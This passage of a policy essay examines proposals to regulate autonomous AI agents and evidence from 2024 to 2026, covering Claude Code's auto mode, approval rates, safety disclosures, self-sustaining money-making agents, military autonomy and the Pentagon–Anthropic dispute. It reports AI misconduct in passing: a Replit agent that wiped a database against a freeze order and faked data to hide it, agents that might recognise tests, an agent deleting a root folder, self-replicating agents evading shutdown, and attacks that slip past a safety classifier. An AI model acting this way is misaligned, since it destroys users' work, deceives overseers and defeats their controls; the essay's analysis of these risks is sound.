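The verdicts under the two *Science* papers depend on the assumption that the agent could not escape. A real regulator would not know whether that was true. If the only evidence were a test that a clever agent could recognise as a test, the regulator would have to set the threshold well below the point of danger, and might ban the coding agent after all. The narrow ban could then become nearly as broad as the bans of May 2023.

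It is also unclear whether the coding agent is a long-term planner, since it could work for a month without planning a month ahead. Suppose it takes one action a minute, or 43,200 in 30 days, and its training multiplied a reward's weight by 0.99 for each action of delay. A reward one day ahead would then have a weight of 0.99¹⁴⁴⁰, less than a millionth of an immediate reward's, so the training would give the agent almost no reason to plan for tomorrow. For a reward at the end of the month to count half as much as an immediate one, the factor would have to be about 0.99998. A regulator could not tell agents trained with these two factors apart by how long they work. Even the training records might be misleading, because a wrapper that keeps repeating a month-long goal can draw long plans from a model whose training rewarded only short ones.

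### Can a law define "agent"?

Experts have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent that a legislature could use. The report of a workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, instead describes four characteristics of increasingly agentic systems. Bengio's proposals variously concern systems that act in the world, systems with autonomy and agency, and systems that plan over long horizons. A company could exploit any of these definitions. For instance, it might divide a month's work among 720 agents that each run for an hour and leave notes for the next, and claim that none of them plans for the long term.

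Bengio replied in the FAQ that general measures such as licences and audits do not depend on the exact form of the technology. Cohen, more bluntly, doubts that anyone can draw a tight boundary around the dangerous agents, expects the law to stop some harmless ones, and thinks it is too dangerous to wait for a better definition. More research would reduce the number of harmless agents stopped. His position is reasonable if the danger is as great as he believes, but it will not persuade a company whose harmless product the law forbids.

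Later work has tried to replace the definition with a measurement. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal limits on how agentic a system can be, like emission standards for cars. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. That would at least treat the 720 one-hour agents as a single process, if the regulator counted their actions together. But a limit won't work if a system can appear less agentic in tests than it is in use, as some cars have appeared cleaner in emissions tests than on the road.

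### Software that nobody can inspect

Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which an inspector can count. An inspector cannot read an AI system's goals from its billions of numerical parameters, and anyone with a copy can hide it on a few disks. One of Bengio's two replies is to put the burden of proof on developers, so that regulators do not have to find faults in a system they cannot see inside. In his December statement, he argues that this would also give companies a strong incentive to pay for safety research, since they could not sell the system without it.

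The other is to monitor what inspectors can see, such as chips and data centres. Bengio argues that governments should know where these and the most advanced models are, as they know where uranium is. Bengio and colleagues also want outside auditors to have on-site access from the start of development, including the ability to examine a model's internals and retrain it. These auditors might find capabilities that a company had missed or concealed.

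These measures work best while a model stays in a few large data centres. A regulator's off-switch is of little use once someone has stolen the model and removed the switch. An inspector also cannot tell from the chips in a registered data centre whether they are training a chatbot or a long-term planner.

### Projects that continue in secret

In his essay, Bengio rejects using a global dictatorship with constant surveillance to find hidden projects. It would destroy democracy, and because such a government would care mainly about keeping its power, it could not be trusted to avoid a catastrophe once it controlled a centralised AI. He prefers oversight of dangerous activities, like the oversight democracies already apply to weapons and large flows of money. Governments could also punish states that started undercover projects, and in his December statement he suggests excluding from the AI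 supply chain countries that refuse to sign an agreement.

As Bengio had argued in the FAQ, secret groups would probably have less money and fewer leading scientists. This is a good reply as long as dangerous systems are expensive. But Bengio and colleagues report that AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these trends cut the cost of the same result by a factor of 3.5 each year. If both continued for five years, a training run that had cost $1 billion would cost about $1.9 million, since 3.5⁵ is about 525. A country might easily detect a $1 billion project but miss a $1.9 million one.

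A fixed limit on computing power would also become too lenient. With algorithms improving at that rate, after five years a developer could get the same performance with about one hundredth of the computation. Bengio accepts that regulators would have to adjust the threshold, but if they kept lowering it, the rules would cover more people and enforcement would become more intrusive. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could eventually leave governments unable to restrain AI at all, and that nobody may be able to tell when this point is near. He recommends acting early to preserve the option of restraint. His argument supports Bengio's urgency, but it also implies that limits on access mostly give governments more time.

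### Large firms and licences

A licensing requirement can protect the companies that already have a licence. A $10 million safety case would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion system but double the cost of a $10 million one. Large companies might also help write a standard that their rivals would find hard to meet.

Bengio shares the worry about concentrated power. In his July testimony, he proposes that a substantial fraction of licence holders be required to spread the benefits of their systems, through public funding or a duty to serve the global public good. Bengio and colleagues would direct the most pressing scrutiny at the few most powerful systems, so the company with the $10 million model might not need a safety case. This reduces the burden on small companies, but one that wanted to grow would still face the barrier when it first tried to compete with the leaders.

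In December, Bengio went further and proposed several non-profit laboratories, funded by governments and spread across liberal democracies. They would share information so that the others could help to defend against any laboratory's system that went rogue or was seized by a would-be dictator. Their boards would include independent academics, civil society and representatives of other countries. The laboratories would break up a corporate monopoly, but they would also create more places where people build extremely capable AI. Bengio warns against starting a race, and the plan depends on the laboratories working out how to control such AI before they build it.

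### Open research

Many academics study AI models that anyone can download. If only licence holders could have the best models, other researchers could no longer examine them independently and might miss faults that the company did not want to find. The sceptic in the FAQ adds that secrecy would slow work on good AI that might protect people from rogue agents.

Bengio concedes that restricting the flow of information would slow research. He would keep sharing results and code in areas that do not endanger the public, but he doubts that a very capable model that was safe when released would stay safe. In his December statement, he points out that people could spend a few hundred dollars and little effort to remove the protections Meta had built into Llama 2. Once a model is on many private machines, nobody can recall it or report what others are doing with it. He therefore wants a regulator,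 not a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful model may be made public.

Cohen compares the research to virology, where some scientists value experiments that make viruses more dangerous because the experiments answer questions that are hard to answer otherwise. He thinks researchers see the benefits of their own work more vividly than its risks, and that a dangerous model, like a dangerous pathogen, is better studied in a contained laboratory. The comparison is fair for a model that could cause mass deaths. But someone has to decide who gets into the laboratory, and if the developer decides, it may admit its critics last. The exemption for low-risk academic research would not help them, because it leaves out the systems they would most need to study.

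## 2024 to 2026: companies sell agents and users give them control

While Bengio and Cohen were asking governments to restrict agents, companies were getting ready to sell them. Customers could now buy both tools and agents and decide how much control to hand over. This made it possible to test premise 2, that autonomy brings an advantage to whoever deploys it, in a way that Gwern and Drexler could only imagine.

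In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could use a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. The company offered it to developers as a public beta and called it "at times cumbersome and error-prone". The Stack (2024) reported that the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks on which people score about 70 to 75%. The next-best model scored 7.7%.

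Anthropic warned that the model might encounter *prompt injections*, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page or document for an agent to follow. It encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Anthropic argued that computer use mostly made it easier for the model to apply skills it already had, so it focused mainly on present harms. It added that computer use might increase the danger once models were capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. This reasoning is sensible for a model that failed about six tasks in seven, but it postpones the harder decision until customers depend on the product.

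By the end of 2025 there were many such products, and they differed in what they did without the user's approval. Staufer and colleagues describe three. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent worked on a computer that OpenAI hosted, and needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. OpenAI published tests of the agent covering biological and nuclear risks, hacking and autonomy. Comet, a web browser from the search company Perplexity, worked by itself once the user had sent a request, and Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of it. Businesses used HubSpot's Breeze to build agents that worked on their customer databases. Breeze required approval by default, but a business could set an agent to start whenever the data changed and run in the background without approval.

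The largest change in a default came in August 2026, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the starting setting for new sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Until then, Claude Code had asked users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. In auto mode, a second AI system, a classifier, checks every action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The change clearly fits Feng and colleagues' description of autonomy as a design decision, since Anthropic changed a setting rather than a model.

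Anthropic said that auto mode made it more practical to leave Claude Opus 5 running for hours. It also said that the classifier reduces risk without eliminating it, and still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that the autonomy that makes agents useful also brings new risks. The company sold agents despite knowing this, though the risks in question were mostly leaked data and deleted files, which are far less severe than the catastrophe in Bengio's premise 4.

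### Who is using them

Agents have spread fastest in large companies. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June on behalf of the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling agents, meaning it had gone beyond experiments and pilots in at least one part of the business. The figure was 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, it stayed at 22%. The large-company figure for 2026 comes from 595 respondents and has a margin of error of about four points, so the rise is probably real if the two years' respondents are comparable.

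These figures are less dramatic than they sound. Tinkoff and colleagues define agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which leaves open whether a person approves the steps. A company also counts as scaling agents if it does so in only one department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the share for each kind of work, and none is high: 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

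Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings to AI, about the same share as a year earlier, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. The earnings question covered all kinds of AI, so the answers can't show how much agents contributed. About a fifth of respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI.

These figures may mean that agents aren't yet worth what they cost, but competition could produce the same figures even if agents do save money. As in the game with two companies, firms might all adopt agents and be no richer for it, for instance because they passed their savings on to customers as lower prices. It may also be too early to tell, because a company that scaled its agents in April has had little time to earn anything from them. The survey cannot separate these explanations, which would take a comparison between companies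 that adopted agents and similar ones that did not. The answer may not matter much for Bengio's argument in the short run, since companies will build agents if they merely *expect* an advantage, but over a decade it would matter a good deal, because few boards will keep paying for agents that bring no advantage.

The evidence of demand is stronger in programming. Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agent use had more than doubled since late 2025, and that people who used Claude Code spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Such heavy use suggests that they find it helpful.

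### How much control users hand over

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports Claude Code usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, when approving each action was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Anthropic interprets this as trust that builds up gradually. That is plausible, and Hendrycks predicted it in his story about the advertising company that dropped its checks. But some of the rise may have other causes. New users may not have found the setting yet, and those who dislike handing over control may stop using the product before they reach 750 sessions, so the users who remain would be the more trusting ones.

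Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A *turn* is the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but had moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something went wrong. The Decoder was more skeptical, noting that they did not intervene much more often. Both readings are reasonable, but an interruption can prevent harm only if someone is watching at the right moment.

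The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks users were giving its models less autonomy than the models could handle. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and the chief executive of Microsoft make similar claims. All three companies sell AI, so they have an interest in customers believing this, but the smooth growth does need some explanation.

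The same study covers 998,481 *tool calls* (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A human appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of the calls, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls in the simplest tasks to 67% in the most complex. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see whether a person checked the work later, so the true figures may be higher or lower.

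By August, Anthropic had reason to think that asking users for approval achieved very little. Claude Code's users approved 97% of the requests they saw. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. A research vendor therefore gave 1,053 paid testers a programming job and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. This drop is good evidence for Gwern's claim that people who only approve a machine's suggestions become worse at checking them.

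The testers were not working on their own files, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. But real users would have to be more than six times as careful as the testers to match the classifier. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model did the grading, and the comparison provides little evidence about unflagged sessions.

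Auto mode is a commercial product roughly like the software Bengio suggested in 2023 for blocking risky actions, but it doesn't offer anything close to the guarantee he wanted. When Apollo Research, a British safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions, its classifier at first missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The test was harsher than ordinary use.

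A better check may not reduce the total number of accidents. In the experiment, the testers let through about 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier about 11%, roughly an eighth as many. If auto mode's convenience led people to give agents eight times as much risky work, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before.

### What developers do about the risk

Developers who build agents feel pressure both to make them autonomous and to restrict them. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. Each developer ranked five risks that applied to their own product. Each then diagrammed one risk that their team had tried to reduce, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the team's safeguards against each.

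Many of the safeguards made the product less of an agent. Seven developers had users confirm or revise the agent's actions. Eight limited the tools it could use, five gave it easier or narrower goals, and 15 fixed some of its steps or answers in advance. One turned an adaptable agent back into a "predefined workflow". Twelve described a trade-off between safety and performance, and one of them said "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product becomes.

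This supports premise 2, because developers evidently think that autonomy is a large part of what they are selling. It also shows developers giving up some of that autonomy. A security team had caught one of these agents trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which holds everything else on the machine, and customers would not keep paying for an agent that did that. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that buyers will want control, in cases where the buyer suffers the damage.

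A company has less reason to address a risk when someone else bears the harm. Lee and colleagues found that developers ranked risks mainly by their effect on the product and the business, and paid less attention to job losses and users' privacy. Eleven developers cited the consequences of breaking regulations as a reason to act, so the law did have an effect. But 22 said that safeguards added engineering work, and nine had put them off for lack of time. These are small, everyday examples of the pressure that Hendrycks described.

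Seventeen of the 35 developers also worried that the safeguards were unreliable, often because the safeguards were themselves AI. A model that checks another model's work can also make mistakes, and the same objection applies to auto mode. All 35 developers worked for one company, and Lee and colleagues chose people with experience of reducing risks, so developers elsewhere may well be less careful.

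A buyer who wanted a safer agent would often find little public information about safety. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 products, 13 of which had the highest levels of autonomy. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that the makers of only four of those 13 had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it. Across all 30 products, public information was missing for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Claude Code was the only product with some information under all eight safety headings, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had some under one. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the agents that act autonomously.

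University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls this "dangerously lagging". The figures cover only what companies had made public by the end of 2025, so some companies that published no safety results may have tested their agents thoroughly. Large customers can also ask for test results privately. But a small business comparing products on the web cannot reward a company for tests it doesn't disclose, and premise 2 concerns what the market rewards.

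### Agents told to make money

Most of the agents discussed so far had a set job. Premise 3 says that some people will set open-ended goals, and in 2026 this became easy to observe. OpenClaw, an agent whose code is public, can work for long periods with little supervision. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes users who have tried to earn money with it by trading and by automating freelance work. The paper also says that users can give recent agents an instruction as simple as "make money" and the agents will work out the rest. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, one of the most autonomous groups consisted of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

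Some people run such agents for purposes other than making money. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) list bounded errands that people might reasonably delegate: comparing prices, disputing an unfair charge, managing subscriptions and getting through paperwork. They argue that anyone who is entitled to use a website should normally be able to send an agent instead. Websites have resisted, and an executive at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with OpenClaw-style access. Because the same program accepts both bounded errands and open-ended goals such as making money, we can't tell much from its popularity about how many users give it open-ended goals.

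Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, is weaker evidence about agents' goals than its fame suggests. Staufer and colleagues say that Moltbook and OpenClaw raised public concern about agents to a new level. People set up the agents that post on Moltbook and can tell them what to write. A strange or menacing post might come from an agent with a vague general instruction or from an owner who dictated every word, and readers cannot tell which from the text alone. To learn about those goals, researchers would have to compare the posts with the owners' instructions.

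Truth Terminal is a chatbot that runs a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues treat it as a partial case of a *self-sovereign agent*, one that pays for its own operation and needs no human to keep it running. How autonomous it was depends on who could veto its posts and move its money. Qu and colleagues also note that most agents of this kind have a single source of income, usually the sale of "meme coins", cryptocurrencies that begin as jokes. They warn that one change in a platform's rules could therefore shut such agents down.

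A full self-sovereign agent would have to pass two tests. The first is financial. Its expected revenue must at least cover its costs:

E[R] ≥ C

where R is revenue over some period and C is the cost of running the model, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite one builder's claim that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. There are 168 hours in a week, so if both figures held for the same agent, it would have $32 left for everything else. These are favourable numbers from two different systems, and the margin is thin.

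To pass the second test, survival, an agent must be able to rent new servers and start copies of itself faster than anyone shuts them down. If ten copies start three new ones a week and cloud companies remove two, switching off any one copy will not end the agent. Qu and colleagues say that no agent yet passes both tests. They cite a benchmark in which an agent called Manus succeeded on 2.5% of freelance projects, though that result is from 2025 and stronger models may have done better since.

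The first reason Qu and colleagues give for releasing such an agent is profit. An agent that can move between providers will keep earning when one of them suspends its account. But a developer who wants the money has a reason to keep some control, because the developer earns nothing if every copy keeps its own wallet. If the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer receives the money but can also cut off the agents' funds by emptying it. Qu and colleagues expect the shared arrangements to come first. Profit therefore seems to lead developers to keep a little control over their agents, and complete release seems to need a different motive.

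Qu and colleagues suggest several motives for releasing an agent that can survive without its creator, including curiosity, ideology and malice. They compare a possible release to the early days of Bitcoin, which began as an experiment. Legal penalties might not deter an anonymous developer who had nothing to gain from staying in touch with the agent. The person who set ChaosGPT its goals apparently wasn't seeking money either, and Bengio's argument holds even if there are only a few such people. So far they lack an agent good enough to survive without them. Qu and colleagues also expect that an agent with no goal except revenue might drift into fraud or spam if these paid better than honest work, so it could cause harm even if its creator intended none.

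### Autonomy or finished work?

Most customers seem to want finished work and to accept whatever autonomy that requires. At Adobe, one team's agents build and check web pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the completed changes. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work overnight and have results ready for review in the morning. Claude Code users approved 97% of individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. They evidently cared more about what the agent set out to do than about each step.

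Customers also want control. Some of the IBM developers' clients insisted on a record of "each and every step" their agents took. Anthropic lets company administrators switch off auto mode for all their staff, and it gave its largest customers extra time before changing their default. In The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026), Bengio argues that businesses need to trace what agents do and know who is accountable for them before they can safely deploy them at scale. The article mentions a software firm, PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its main database and the back-ups. In another case, Replit's coding agent wiped a database after being told to freeze all changes, then generated false data to cover this up. Both buyers and sellers had a reason to prevent a repeat, since the customers bore the damage.

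But buyers keep some controls and drop others. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of approving actions that they were starting to bypass the checks entirely. In June 2026, a quarter of Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. Users keep logs and spending limits because these take none of their time, and they keep a final review because they have to look at the work anyway. Approval in the middle of a task is the first control they drop, though it is the one a regulator might most like to require.

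The evidence so far supports Gwern on small decisions, which people hand over as soon as approving them becomes a nuisance, and Drexler on large ones, since people still mostly choose the tasks and judge the results. But nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where tests catch many mistakes and a programmer can usually undo the rest. Customers in medicine or finance may be more cautious, or they may hand over control just as readily and find the mistakes harder to undo.

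The preference for finished work is only mildly reassuring. As agents can finish longer jobs, more happens between the plan people approve and the result they review. A programmer can follow a job of twenty actions but not one that runs all night. Giving an agent a set task also doesn't ensure that it will use only acceptable means, since the agents behind the break-ins of 2026 had set tasks too. Companies can therefore end up running very autonomous agents even if no customer wanted autonomy for its own sake.

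## 2023 to 2026: armed forces and autonomous systems

Armies have a more pressing reason to hand control to AI agents than a payroll company whose engineers are tired of clicking "approve", because armies have enemies trying to defeat them. Geoffrey Hinton made this argument to *MIT Technology Review* in May 2023, the week he announced that he was leaving Google. Nguyen, in *'Godfather of AI' warns that 'bad actors like Putin or DeSantis' could...*, quotes him as saying that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to make "hyper-intelligent robots with the goal of killing Ukrainians". Hinton added that anyone who wants such robots to be good at killing doesn't want to "micromanage" them. Fortune (2023) reports another interview from that week, in which he described a "nightmare scenario" where someone like Putin gives robots the ability to create their own subgoals.

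Hinton is making two claims. The first, that Putin would build such robots, is a guess about one man. The second, that a machine fights better when it can choose its own methods, is general and would apply equally to a democratic country defending itself. Many armies already give soldiers this freedom under a doctrine called mission command, in which the commander states the purpose and subordinates work out how to achieve it. But a lieutenant ordered to take a bridge usually understands, without being told, that he shouldn't shell the hospital next to it.

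Bengio's military example was an AI that an army orders to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure. This goal is open-ended because the enemy keeps repairing its computers and the order does not list the permitted means. Under Bengio's definition, an AI system can be autonomous even if the only goals it sets are subgoals of a human order. An agent could therefore be dangerous in his sense while obeying its commander.

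### Choosing a target is not choosing a goal

Most autonomous weapons are much simpler than this. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input".

A drone could be ordered to search a square five kilometres on each side for 30 minutes and dive at any vehicle shaped like a tank. It would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon because nobody approves the particular target. It might mistake a tractor for a tank and kill the farmer driving it. But it couldn't extend its search, buy fuel or work out that it would destroy more tanks if nobody could recall it. An agent told to win the air war, and given control over aircraft, supplies and communications, might have reasons to do all three.

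Armies' purchases of the drone support premise 2 because they show that some autonomy is worth having in war, but they are not evidence that anyone wants a machine to run a whole war. Four pressures push armed forces toward autonomy, some further than others.

### Why commanders hand over decisions

In Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones by watching video from the drone's camera, and jammers near the target often cut the link just before impact. Developers responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and software on the drone follows it and steers the rest of the way. If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, the software steers without the pilot for the last 20 seconds.

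Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of such drones from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones an army needs for each hit falls from nearly seven to fewer than two.

This is a large gain from very little autonomy, since the pilot still picks the target. Both armies also get around jamming by controlling drones through a trailing optical fibre, which no jammer can block, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but its popularity suggests that commanders want drones that hit their targets and care little whether autonomy makes that possible. Drones that strike without a human choosing the target seem to be rare so far. Activists say that some have appeared in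 conflict zones but have not been widely deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships, since 1980. The crew still decides when to switch it to automatic, but it can then detect an incoming missile and fire by itself. A missile that appears 15 kilometres away at 300 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds, and if several arrive together, nobody has time to consider each one. Drexler had expected people to hand over decisions that must be made faster than a human can make them.

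Speed also affects decisions that could wait. The Israeli army has used two systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to help identify alleged targets in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons because they support human decisions. But it also relays a warning that operators may come to approve a computer's recommendations automatically and no longer exercise real control. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through, even without the pressure of war. If officers check targets no more carefully than those testers checked commands, keeping a human in the process may make little difference to who gets killed.

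If one operator supervises 100 drones and needs 30 seconds to judge each proposed attack, judging one attack per drone takes 50 minutes. An army that wants thousands of drones must therefore train thousands of pilots or let the drones do more by themselves.

In August 2023 the US Defense Department announced the Replicator initiative, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline the Pentagon had hundreds, and it moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It kept the programme's aim, but the shortfall shows that a military can want many more autonomous machines than it is able to buy and make work together.

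Fear of a rival's lead also puts pressure on armed forces to build autonomous systems. Replicator's purpose was to offset China's advantage in numbers. Putin told students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", as Nguyen recalls. Unlike the other pressures, this one doesn't depend on whether autonomous systems work. A general who doubts that drone swarms are useful may still pay for them in case the enemy's prove effective.

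Jamming, speed and numbers can all explain why an army would let a machine pick targets within a set area and time, but none of them requires giving the machine an open-ended goal. Fear of a rival could lead an army to grant more autonomy, because there is no level at which it can feel safe.

### Cyber operations and planning software

Cyber operations come closer to Bengio's example because a program inside an enemy's network often can't contact its owners. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its designers had to specify the target beforehand, and it attacked only industrial controllers in one particular arrangement.

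NotPetya was less selective. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for releasing it against Ukraine in 2017, and it also crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk. Neither program could make a plan or set a subgoal, but both show that governments will release software they cannot call back, even when it may spread beyond the target. An agent that could improvise inside an unfamiliar network would be more useful than either, so cyber units probably want one. It is hard to tell whether they already have one, because the public mostly learns of operations that the victims discover.

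Planning software matters because it deals with the large decisions that Drexler expected people to keep. In March 2025 the Pentagon announced Thunderforge, a project in which AI agents help military staff draft and compare plans. Armed forces have also used general language models in real operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays a report that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the Pentagon was still using Claude in March 2026 to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

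These reports do not make clear whether Claude carried out actions or only answered questions. If it summarised intelligence for an officer, it was a tool AI. The officer could still come to depend on it, particularly if the war moved too fast for anyone to prepare a plan without it. But dependence on advice is weaker evidence for Hinton's prediction than a machine commanding troops, and these reports describe no such machine.

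### Commanders want obedience

An army also has strong reasons to avoid weapons that make their own decisions. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls autonomous weapons "unpredictable". A commander has to coordinate thousands of people and machines, so a very capable weapon that turns up in the wrong place may be worse than a mediocre one that follows the plan.

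This preference for obedience protects against faults that commanders can see in exercises. It would protect less against an agent that behaved well in exercises because it recognised them. This is the problem Cohen raises about testing agents, and it applies to generals as much as to regulators.

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It neither bans them nor requires a person to approve every attack. The 2023 version requires the following:

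- The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask for instructions.
- Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions.
- Senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before the forces field it.

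Some defensive weapons, such as Phalanx, don't need this approval if people supervise them, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

A weapon limited in time and area can hardly have an open-ended goal, so the directive would rule out the robots Hinton described. However, it does not apply to cyber operations, and Bengio's agent would need no approval under it. The directive is also the department's own policy, so a defence secretary could loosen it without asking Congress.

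### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. A contract on those terms would allow fully autonomous weapons that pass review, since the directive permits them. Anthropic, which was already supplying the military, refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

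Anthropic objected to the weapons on the grounds that AI was not yet reliable enough for them, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon replied that once it buys a technology, it must be free to use it for anything lawful, and that a private vendor should not decide how the military operates. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

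The Pentagon then did more than find another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed forcing Anthropic to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Days later, on 27 February 2026, he declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In March the Pentagon made the designation formal under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, one for each law.

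In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government was free to choose another vendor but had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic had no secret access to its models after delivering them, as the government had argued it might. She thought it inconsistent for the government to call Anthropic a saboteur days after trying to compel it to supply the military.

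The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Claude had also reportedly refused some government tasks, though Anthropic later fixed this. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

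The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in department work, while the rest of the federal government may still buy it. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

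The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". As he describes them, the terms would rule out much more than the two uses described in accounts of the court cases.

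Both sides appealed to predictability. Anthropic feared a weapon that would make lethal mistakes, and the appeals court took seriously the Pentagon's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A commander's wish for obedience can therefore be a reason to remove limits that somebody else built in, as well as a reason for caution.

The case offers evidence both for and against premise 4. It counts against the premise that Anthropic saw a danger and gave up a real advantage although no law required it to. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But it had plenty of other customers and raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, so it could afford to refuse. A firm that depended on military contracts probably couldn't. The refusal may also be temporary, since an objection to unreliable AI weakens as AI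 becomes more reliable.

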